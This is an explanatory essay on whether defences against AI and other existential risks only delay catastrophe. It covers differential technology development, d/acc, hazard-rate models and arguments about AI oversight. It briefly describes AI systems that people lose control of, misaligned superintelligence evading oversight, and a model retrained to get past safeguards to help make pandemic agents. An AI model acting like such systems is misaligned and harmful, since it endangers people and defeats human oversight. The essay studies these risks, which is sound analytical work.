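# Do defences against AI risk only buy time? Differential technology development, d/acc and accelerationism

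## The three strategies and the objection that defences only buy time

Differential technology development, d/acc and accelerationism are three answers to the question of how fast, and in what order, people should build powerful technologies when some of them could end civilisation. The question predates modern AI and also covers engineered viruses and nuclear weapons. AI is now central to it because a sufficiently capable AI system could speed up research in every other field, including the dangerous ones. Supporters of differential technology development and d/acc put much of their hope in defences such as vaccines, secure software and better institutions. Their critics reply that no defence is perfect, and that an imperfect one only postpones the disaster.

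That reply appeared in its plainest form in a short exchange in April 2025. On 14 April, Michael Nielsen (2025) asked in *ASI existential risk* where people worried about artificial superintelligence should put their effort. Nielsen is a researcher at the Astera Institute who earlier worked on quantum computing and neural networks. He argued that most work on making AI systems do what people want speeds up the AI companies while leaving the world as exposed as before to dangerous technologies. The neglected work, in his view, is differential technology development, d/acc and what he calls coceleration, roughly the advance of safety together with capability. In a postscript that June, he admitted that he could see many small, concrete steps but no complete route by which this programme succeeds.

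Three days after Nielsen's essay appeared, Chris Leong replied in a comment under Matrice Jacobine's post of the same title (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Leong praised the writing but rejected the essay's priority, arguing that imperfect defences of this kind "only buy time", whereas an aligned superintelligence, if one were possible, could reach "a degree of perfection beyond that of human institutions" and so provide a stable long-term solution. Leong thought that plans with weaker AI systems or more limited alignment mostly could not provide one. The two-paragraph comment gives no argument for this judgement beyond a remark that the material in Nielsen's essay supports it.

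### The terms

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen counts only tasks that have a reasonably clear standard of "better" and at which humans aren't already near the ceiling, as they are at noughts and crosses. He also takes the term to imply a considerable ability to act in the physical world.

Writers often conflate two senses of alignment. An aligned AI system may be one that reliably does what its makers or users intend, or one that reliably does what is good. Leong's claim depends on which sense is meant, but Leong did not say. A superintelligence that perfectly obeys its owner is only as safe as the owner, so a solution for everybody seems to require either a superintelligence that reliably does good or an owner everybody can trust.

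An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. If a pandemic killed a tenth of the world's people and the rest recovered, it would be horrific but not existential. Nielsen uses "existential risk" more loosely, as shorthand that also covers disasters killing hundreds of millions, because such a disaster could set off wars and collapses that lead to an existential catastrophe.

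### The three strategies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development in 2002. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he restates the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. Even someone who believes that humanity will eventually invent everything it can has reason to want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones.

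Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, launched d/acc in a 2023 essay. He wants to speed up technologies that favour the defender over the attacker and that spread power instead of concentrating it. The d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observed that d/acc overlaps considerably with Bostrom's principle, though Buterin puts more weight on getting the market to pay for protective work. Nielsen thought neither man had worked out how to do that.

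Accelerationists, whose best-known movement is effective accelerationism (e/acc), want AI developed as fast as possible. They argue that delay harms the people whom faster medicine and growth would have saved, and that societies can deal with new harms as they appear. History gives this second claim some support. Even Nielsen grants that for every leaded petrol or asbestos there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects such just-in-time fixes to keep working in the short term, but doubts they will work for a technology that improves faster than institutions can adapt.

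### The vulnerable world hypothesis

That doubt rests on Bostrom's picture of technology in general, in which human creativity is like drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible invention or discovery. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom puts this down to luck, since humanity doesn't check a ball's colour before drawing it and can't put one back.

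His vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines that condition by three features of the present world. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake. Actors also have varied motives. A great many pursue money, power or status, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at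 high cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts as devastation the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, so the term covers outcomes short of extinction. He also states a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. The weaker version could easily be true while the stronger is false, and evidence for the weaker does not carry over to the stronger.

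Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of physics in which Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, finds in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would make the same discovery or guess it from the commotion. Governments could ban glass and confiscate batteries, but scraps would remain everywhere. Hundreds of people each destroying a city would be enough to end civilisation, and Bostrom thinks a population of billions would contain that many who would do it, whether out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion.

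The outcome depends on how destructive each attack is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

Easy destruction by small groups is only one of the kinds of vulnerability he describes. States might face strong incentives to strike first with weapons that only states can build. Millions of people might each profit from doing a little damage that adds up to ruin, as in a much worse version of global warming. An experiment might also go catastrophically wrong even though everyone involved took ordinary care.

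Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, doom does not follow, because a vulnerability can close again, for instance when protective technology becomes good enough and cheap enough. Where that never happens, he looks to much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom, who named differential technological development, wrote in this 2019 paper that it can help to "buy a little time", the phrase central to Leong's later objection. He added that on its own it does not solve vulnerabilities that persist because protection is much harder to develop than destruction.

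### Recipes for ruin, and fire

Nielsen introduced a narrower idea than Bostrom's hypothesis, the "recipe for ruin", in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He later described it as a technology that is cheap and easy to make and deploy, and able to end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 per cent of people. Bostrom's black balls can be fantastically expensive, and his threshold for harm is 15 per cent. The 2025 essay at first treats the two ideas as the same, but the June postscript corrects this with regard to cost. Even the first superintelligence would probably not meet the strict definition of a recipe for ruin, because building it would take enormous resources, though Nielsen expects cheap ones to follow.

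Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. Nielsen's candidates are engineered viruses, simple nuclear weapons (though the shortage of fissile material remains a barrier) and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings as well as on physics. Nielsen pointed out in 2023, for example, that whether a molecule causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets. Defenders can therefore make a recipe stop working by changing the surroundings. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen had come to prefer asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time to asking whether the hypothesis is true. The great powers could cause mayhem but not extinction in 1900, but by 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence by using a sizeable share of the world's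 resources.

Nielsen uses fire to argue that causing immense destruction can be cheap and easy, which many people feel is impossible. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause many deaths and millions or even billions of dollars of damage. This happens every year, even though society spends heavily to prevent it. He puts US spending on fire defence in 2014 at $273 billion and losses at $55 billion, together about 1.9 per cent of GDP.

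The figures come from *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (2017), by Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, which covers building fires but not wildfires or vehicle fires. The $273 billion includes $46.9 billion that nobody spent, an estimate of what it would cost to replace volunteer fire departments with paid ones. Most of the loss figure is also a valuation, with $40.4 billion for deaths and injuries and $13.2 billion for property. Between 1980 and 2014, in constant dollars, annual losses fell from $105.0 billion to $55.4 billion while expenditure rose from $113.5 billion to $273.1 billion. Zhuang and colleagues believe that fire protection saves very large sums but consider the savings impossible to calculate.

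The fire example answers the intuition about cost, because a tiny input can cause terrible damage and the defender may spend about five dollars for every dollar still lost. But it is weak evidence that imperfect defences fail in the end. Fires get through every day, and society carries on because no single fire destroys everything. Nielsen is worried about something a few orders of magnitude more damaging, where a society could not absorb the failures and learn from them.

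### Two dangers that a defence must meet

AI could cause such a failure if people used AI systems to do harm, or if the systems themselves acted against people.

Nielsen's example of harm by people is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, some of them trained in science. Its leaders first predicted the apocalypse, then tried to cause it. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and prospected for uranium on a sheep station in Australia. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than they had intended. Groups with such aims have mostly been incompetent, and Nielsen fears that superintelligence would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

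The other danger is that people lose control of AI systems, which could happen without a malicious group such as a cult. Developers have commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals with little supervision, and people may give these systems more and more control until they can't easily take it back. An AI system that ran a country's electricity and transport could do enormous harm without any new weapon.

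Nielsen thinks that arguing over which of these to fear is a mistake, since the underlying problem is the power that the machines confer, whoever or whatever wields it. That diagnosis is fair, but a defence has to work against a particular kind of attacker. Police can arrest a cultist, and the threat of prison deters most people, but neither helps much against software that can copy itself. Relying on AI systems to guard networks is also a problem if those systems are the attackers. Aligning AI systems with users' intentions removes much of the danger of the systems acting on their own, but does nothing to stop a user who intends a massacre. Some measures, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, help against both dangers, but others may help against only one.

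### The objection in premises

Spelled out, the objection behind Leong's comment runs roughly as follows.

1. Means of causing an existential catastrophe exist, or will exist, within reach of some people or AI systems.
2. No defence that human institutions can build stops every attempt to use them.
3. The attempts never stop.
4. Therefore, sooner or later, one of them succeeds.

The first premise is close to the stronger version of Bostrom's hypothesis and has the least direct evidence. Another commenter on the same page, Sharmake, doubted that any plausible physical technology outside biotechnology, and maybe nanotechnology, could be a recipe for ruin. The second premise is supported by the examples of fire and of the safeguards that developers build into AI models. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely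 downloadable model to give far more help towards making pandemic agents. The third premise relies on the apocalyptic residual, the idea that among enough people, some will always want to use a recipe for ruin. The step from these premises to the conclusion is a matter of probability, and it needs more than a risk that is never zero.

Leong then adds a further claim:

5. An aligned superintelligence, if one is possible, could protect the world with a reliability beyond any human institution, and so would give a stable solution where weaker measures mostly give a delay.

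This claim does not follow from the other four. Bostrom accepts that some vulnerabilities could outlast any head start, and he proposes policing and global governance for them. Nielsen denies that anyone can solve the problem permanently, because even a posthuman civilisation would have to worry about whatever it built next.

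## When an imperfect defence only delays a catastrophe

If the premises of Leong's objection are true, the risk of catastrophe is never zero. But a catastrophe is certain only if the risk also stays high enough for long enough, and we can calculate how high it must stay.

### Adding up the hazard

The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance of catastrophe per year at time t, given that none has happened yet. To last a century, a civilisation has to get through every short interval in that century, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances in each interval. As the intervals become very short, the chance of surviving to time T becomes

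S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

where the integral is all the hazard up to T added together. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the total over all time the cumulative risk. A civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely if, and only if, this total is finite. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

The rates in the table are illustrations, not estimates. Even a pessimistic estimate of the risk, 20 per cent a century, works out to only about 0.22 per cent a year.

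| Hazard rate per year | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Constant 0.5% | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by 5% a year | 82.0% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| 0.5%, falling by 5% a year | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1%, falling slowly, as 1/(100 + t) | 50.0% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by 5% a year towards a floor of 0.01% | 81.3% | 74.2% | 0 |

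If the annual rate of catastrophe, h, is constant, Leong is right. The average wait is then 1/h, or 100 years at 1 per cent, and a defence that halves the rate only doubles the wait to 200 years.

If the hazard keeps falling by a fixed percentage, the total is the starting rate divided by the rate of decline. For a hazard that starts at 1 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, that is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−0.2), about 82 per cent. Halving the starting rate raises this to about 90 per cent, and so does making the hazard fall twice as fast. A slower decline still helps. The cost of fire losses in the United States fell by just under 2 per cent a year between 1980 and 2014, and an existential hazard that started at 1 per cent and fell at that pace would leave a 59 per cent chance of lasting survival. (Nothing suggests that the two would in fact move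 alike.)

Catastrophe is also certain eventually if the hazard falls towards zero too slowly, as in the fifth row, where the total hazard over time grows without limit.

The last row is awkward for both sides. If the risk never falls below 0.01 per cent a year, catastrophe is certain in the end, so in the strict sense the defence only buys time. But few people would call the defence a failure, because three-quarters of these civilisations survive the first thousand years, and those that do last another ten thousand on average.

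The objection that an imperfect defence only delays a catastrophe holds if the hazard stays above some fixed level or falls too slowly, but its premises don't rule out a faster fall. The hazard also need not change in proportion to effort. An epidemic, for example, dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. But each new dangerous invention, which Bostrom compares to a black ball drawn from an urn, could push the hazard back up.

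### A defence that holds until something better arrives

A defence doesn't have to last for ever if something else will eventually end the danger. *State space of x-risk trajectories*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes history as heading for one of two kinds of stable future, existential catastrophe or existential safety, so what matters is which it reaches first.

Suppose that a permanent solution arrives at a constant rate of s per year while the hazard stays at h. The chance that neither has happened by time t is exp(−(s + h)t). Multiplying this by s, and adding up over all t, gives the chance that the solution comes first:

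s/(s + h)

With s at 2 per cent and h at 1 per cent, the chance of permanent safety is 67 per cent. If a defence halves h, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Doubling s would have the same effect, because the chance depends only on the ratio of s to h. Halving a constant hazard, which only delayed catastrophe in the table, here adds 13 percentage points to the chance of permanent safety.

This is a problem for Leong's use of the objection. If an aligned superintelligence would make the world permanently safe, as Leong supposes, the world must survive until it is built, and a defence that buys time makes that more likely.

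The solution might also fail. Let q be the chance that it works, and suppose that if it doesn't, the failure is itself a catastrophe, as a misaligned superintelligence might be. The chance of reaching safety is then

q × s/(s + h)

At a q of 90 per cent, the two figures above become 60 and 72 per cent. (If a failed attempt does no harm and people simply try again, q belongs inside the formula instead, and s becomes qs.)

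Builders may be able to raise q by taking longer. Suppose that hasty builders finish at a rate of 2 per cent a year and succeed half the time, while careful ones finish at 1 per cent a year and succeed 80 per cent of the time. With a background hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance of reaching safety is 33 per cent for hasty builders and 40 per cent for careful ones. If the hazard is halved, the chances rise to 40 and 53 per cent. If the hazard is above 3 per cent, haste is better. In this example, then, defences against other dangers strengthen the case for building the solution carefully.

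The formula treats s and h as independent, which they may not be. If people feel safer and put less work into a permanent solution, s could fall along with h. If both halve, the chance that the solution comes first doesn't change.

### State risk and transition risk

The hazard h corresponds to what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a state risk, which comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The failure chance 1 − q corresponds to a transition risk, or step risk, which comes from passing into a new condition. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, because it could happen in any year in which countries hold the weapons. Building the first superintelligence is mostly a transition risk.

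Delaying superintelligence allows more time for alignment research but prolongs exposure to other existential risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 per cent a year, so if they were the only other danger, waiting would clearly reduce the total risk. Waiting increases the total risk when all the other risks together add more than about 1 per cent a year. The 50 per cent and one-point figures are guesses, as McAleese says, and estimates of the best date for superintelligence, such as those in Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are sensitive to such inputs.

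The complaint that a defence "only buys time" makes most sense for state risks. Before a transition, people need time to prepare, though a delay helps only if they use it. If researchers learn nothing during a ten-year delay, q is the same at the end, and the world has faced ten more years of state risk.

A series of transitions can add up to something very like a state risk. If companies keep building more powerful systems, and each new one has some chance of ending civilisation, the hazard continues for as long as they keep building. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss an earlier model of this kind by the economist Charles Jones, in which technological development is a game of Russian roulette. If each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous whenever it comes, pulling faster makes no difference to whether humanity survives, but stopping does. To call the arrival of superintelligence a single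 transition is therefore to assume that the first superintelligence that works will prevent all the later ones or make them safe.

### The time of perils

For the total hazard to be finite, the present danger has to be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". On this view, humanity has gained the means to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to manage them, and if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will drop to a low level and stay there.

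The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the drop will be large enough. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) starts from a model in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting the risk by a tenth in this century and every later one, from 20 per cent to 18, would add only five-ninths of a century. Here again, partial protection appears to add little because the model assumes a constant risk.

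Thorstad then lets the risk fall after a number of dangerous centuries. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 per cent to 18, is now worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries instead, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries. If it lasts two but the later risk is 1 per cent a century, the cut is worth 1.6. Action now therefore has the enormous value that some philosophers claim for it only if the time of perils is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

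Thorstad finds little reason to expect either. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither says much about how. If the world united politically and governments cared about everyone's survival, not just that of their own citizens, the government of a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would value survival at most 20 times as much as before. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by a factor orders of magnitude greater than that. Settling other planets would protect humanity from natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but engineered diseases and hostile AI systems could follow the settlers. Ord puts all natural risks at one in ten thousand over the next century, against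 one in six for existential risk as a whole.

These doubts show that the case for a steep fall in risk is weak, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. They also challenge a demanding claim, that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If the risk fell to and stayed at 0.1 per cent a century, catastrophe would still be certain eventually, but it would take about 100,000 years on average. A defence could be well worth having even if it didn't meet Thorstad's standard of astronomical value.

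Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage such risks. The argument therefore leaves open a route close to the one Leong favours. It is a stronger objection to the view that wiser institutions will reduce the risk on their own.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have the most developed account of why the risk might fall without such an entity. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Technology makes the world more dangerous but also makes people richer. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls, similar to the pattern in pollution that economists call a Kuznets curve. Under some conditions, the hazard falls fast enough to make the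 cumulative risk finite, even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this model, by Aschenbrenner alone, because consumption drives the risk in it, while most pessimists worry about the technology itself. The 2024 version largely fixes this, because in it more advanced technology directly raises the hazard unless policy changes. It doesn't resolve Thorstad's other objection that real governments are not ideal planners. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let the others pay for it. The result therefore shows that a rich world could afford to make itself safe, but not whether countries would spend the money.

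The paper also warns that if technology stops at a level where the hazard is above zero, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but a civilisation that kept returning to 1924 would go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again and again. By the same logic, if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving faster through the dangerous levels lowers the cumulative risk, or leaves it unchanged if catastrophe was certain anyway.

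This is a strong argument for acceleration, but it holds only if every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k while protective measures, on a separate schedule, divide the hazard by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk is finite. If people speed up only the dangerous technology, so that k is 1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but so slowly that catastrophe becomes certain.

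### The argument that safety makes failure worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further than Leong and argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that buying time can do harm. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so if she gets it she will die instead of breaking a few bones. They think safety measures for AI may work the same way, by letting AI systems become more powerful before something goes wrong.

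Their argument has four premises:

1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
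4. Common Decency: if one expects an action to make things go worse, one shouldn't do it.

It follows that people shouldn't provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe. They don't extend the argument to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking a front door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

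Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One, from optimists, is that failure isn't certain because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible parts, such as regulators, programmers and off-switches, whose reliability is limited ("bottlenecking"). They add that near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, which causing damage does not, just as hitting a bullseye is much harder than hitting the board (the "perfection barrier"). Finally, they argue that if people use AI to improve safety, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate, and with very powerful systems even a brief lapse could be disastrous ("equilibrium fluctuation").

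Holists also consider everything that happens after the first failure. Some hope that people will learn from it, and some think AI's benefits will outweigh even a final disaster. Others point out that even if catastrophe is coming anyway, it is still worth preventing smaller disasters before then. Cappelen and colleagues answer the hope that people will learn by arguing that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. They consider any attempt to weigh AI's total benefits against its harms too speculative to rely on. They also note that preventing smaller disasters would give the AI industry a better safety record, which might attract more money and bring the catastrophe sooner.

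Mitigators accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this faces the same three obstacles, and that some harm, such as death, can't be undone. Measures that make the timing of failure more variable could be bad even if the average date stays the same, because the extra damage from late failures would outweigh the damage avoided by early ones. But they don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, so long as it doesn't encourage faster development of powerful AI. In the climbing analogy, they also allow that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, since a falling climber can grab them.

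Many of the defences that Nielsen and Buterin want, such as vaccines and secure software, protect people whether or not AI systems become more powerful, and don't by themselves help anyone build a stronger system. The argument that an imperfect defence only delays a catastrophe applies more strongly to measures inside AI companies that make a stronger system safe enough to sell.

### Which premise carries the conclusion

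Certain Failure, the claim that the cumulative risk of failure is infinite, looks like the obvious weak point, because the three obstacles don't establish it. Bottlenecks keep the risk above zero every year, but it could still fall fast enough for the total to be finite. Fluctuations guarantee failure in the long run only if bad ones remain likely. If the chance of a disastrous lapse were 1 per cent in one generation of AI systems and halved with each new generation, the chances would add up to 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues expect lapses to become more dangerous as AI becomes more powerful. They may be right, but that forecast doesn't follow from the fallibility of people and machines.

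The definition of failure also matters. Many people would accept that AI will sooner or later cause an accident that kills 10,000 people, but that doesn't commit them to thinking that AI will end civilisation.

Even if failure is certain, Getting Worse also assumes that an early AI failure stops development, or at least makes it safer, though none of the four premises states this separately. The climber is better off falling from four feet because the fall ends her climb. If she got up and resumed climbing from the same height, withholding the chalk would injure her without saving her. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is larger, but it is still the right thing to do.

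Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) make this assumption explicit in *AI Survival Stories*. In their Crucial Scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned further research.

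An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on each assumption. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 50 per cent if development continues without a certain safety measure. The measure lowers this to 40 per cent, but it also prevents an early accident that would have had a 10 per cent chance of leading to a lasting ban. Without the measure, the overall chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent of 50 per cent, or 45 per cent, so the measure is worth having. If the accident had a 30 per cent chance of leading to a ban, the overall chance without the measure would be 35 per cent, and the measure would make things worse. In general, leaving aside the accident's victims, the measure does harm only when the accident would reduce the later risk by more than the measure does.

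Certain Failure makes that test very easy to pass, because the measure then doesn't reduce the later risk at all and any chance of a ban outweighs it. If failure isn't certain, the argument has to show that accidents reliably lead to lasting bans, and the evidence for this is slight. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider the reply that only a large failure would end all climbing, because a small one would be too mild. They call this somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive answer. If the reply is right, early accidents do little good. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne were also doubtful that unrest over automation might lead to a ban on AI. They knew of no good historical example of worries about labour unrest permanently ending automation in a field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also stressed that they want people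 to make use of accidents that happen rather than cause them.

### Oversight that has to last for thousands of years

*AI Survival Stories* also contains a version of Leong's objection that applies to one particular defence. It sorts the futures in which humanity survives AI into four kinds. In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity, either because its goals are compatible with human survival (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable any system that means to do so (oversight).

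Oversight is the imperfect defence among these. The dangerous systems still exist and still have goals incompatible with human survival, so the risk lasts as long as they do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne measure survival over a few thousand years, and on that scale even small risks accumulate. A 90 per cent chance of surviving 3,000 years would require a constant risk of about 0.0035 per cent a year, or one in 28,000. Oversight is unlikely to be that reliable, because a human supervisor can miss something and a shutdown switch can jam.

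Better safety technology might reduce the hazard, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that it would stay low. They argue that researchers will keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems are safe. Developers may also find that they can gain a lot of power by giving up a little control, and over the long run they may be unable to resist. This is a better reason to expect a persistent hazard than human fallibility alone, because it explains why people would trade each improvement in safety for more power. It also depends on what companies choose to do, and laws or agreements could change those choices.

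The requirement of thousands of years comes partly from how the paper estimates the overall chance of survival. It assesses each kind of protection assuming that the ones before it have failed, so oversight has to protect humanity with no ban or alignment to take over from it. In the terms used above, s is zero. If researchers instead had a 2 per cent chance of solving alignment each year, the average wait would be 50 years. With an oversight hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving 3,000 years on oversight alone, but a 95 per cent chance of reaching the solution before a catastrophe.

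Leonard Dung pointed out another omission, a world with many superintelligent systems in which the aligned ones restrain the rest. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this as a possible fifth way to survive, and agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. They added that misaligned systems might still be able to destroy humanity fairly easily in such a world, and that aligned systems might be weaker if alignment reduces capability somewhat.

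## Differential technology development: changing the order in which technologies arrive

If a dangerous technology arrives before there is any defence against it, the world is most exposed in the years between the two. Differential technology development tries to shorten that interval or to develop the defence first. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg cites an old precedent in the followers of Mo Zi, who developed and taught siege defence in China's Warring States era in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

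### Bostrom's idea and the completion conjecture

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom arrived at the idea through doubts about bans. He argued that governments probably can't stop everyone from developing a technology that has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because small violations do little damage, but not for nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, since a single release could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could use it as a weapon. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

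The 2002 paper also listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help with the other dangers, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept this argument about order but gave much more weight to working out how to control such a system before building it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as an example of the strategy.

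The 2014 book also discusses the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom had stated by 2009. According to the conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Sandberg grants that this is false taken literally, because resources are finite and there are far more possible machines than anyone could build. In the serious version, an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that somebody in it wanted.

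The conjecture doesn't specify when each technology will arrive, so steering could still change the order. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and nobody built most of it until 1991, although the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts. Sandberg also sees no strong reason that long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas, and the world would still have ended up with both technologies.

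The conjecture also applies to defences. If a good defence is possible, people will eventually have it, provided they survive that long. The exposed period will therefore end, and any catastrophe prevented during it will have been prevented permanently. The strategy would help much less against what Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls dominant recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers implausible. He thinks the only protection against such a recipe would probably be to suppress the research that leads to it.

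### What history shows about steering technology

Sandberg reviews many attempts to ban or restrict technologies and finds that none worked completely. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but code crossed borders too easily. Decades of effort against recreational drugs have drastically reduced scientific research on them, but production and use remain widespread. Other restrictions have worked better. A treaty against blinding laser weapons came into force in 1998, before any army had used them in battle. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked partly because the materials and equipment are hard to get, and bans on human cloning have held largely because few people want it.

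Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide on a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. Advanced AI is a mixed case because training the largest models takes data centres that are hard to hide, but demand is enormous and a finished model is easy to copy.

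Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of leaky bans. House locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also finds it plausible that public opposition stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, without an outright ban. Differential technology development can succeed through a long delay, so Sandberg's finding that every ban leaks is less damaging to it than to a plan that relies on permanent prohibition.

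Governments have also sped technologies up. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by at least a decade, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was driven by an arms race. Solar power is a more encouraging precedent. People deliberately developed it as a substitute for fossil fuels and kept investing in it while it was uncompetitive. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total shipped, and at that rate ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth.

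### How the method works

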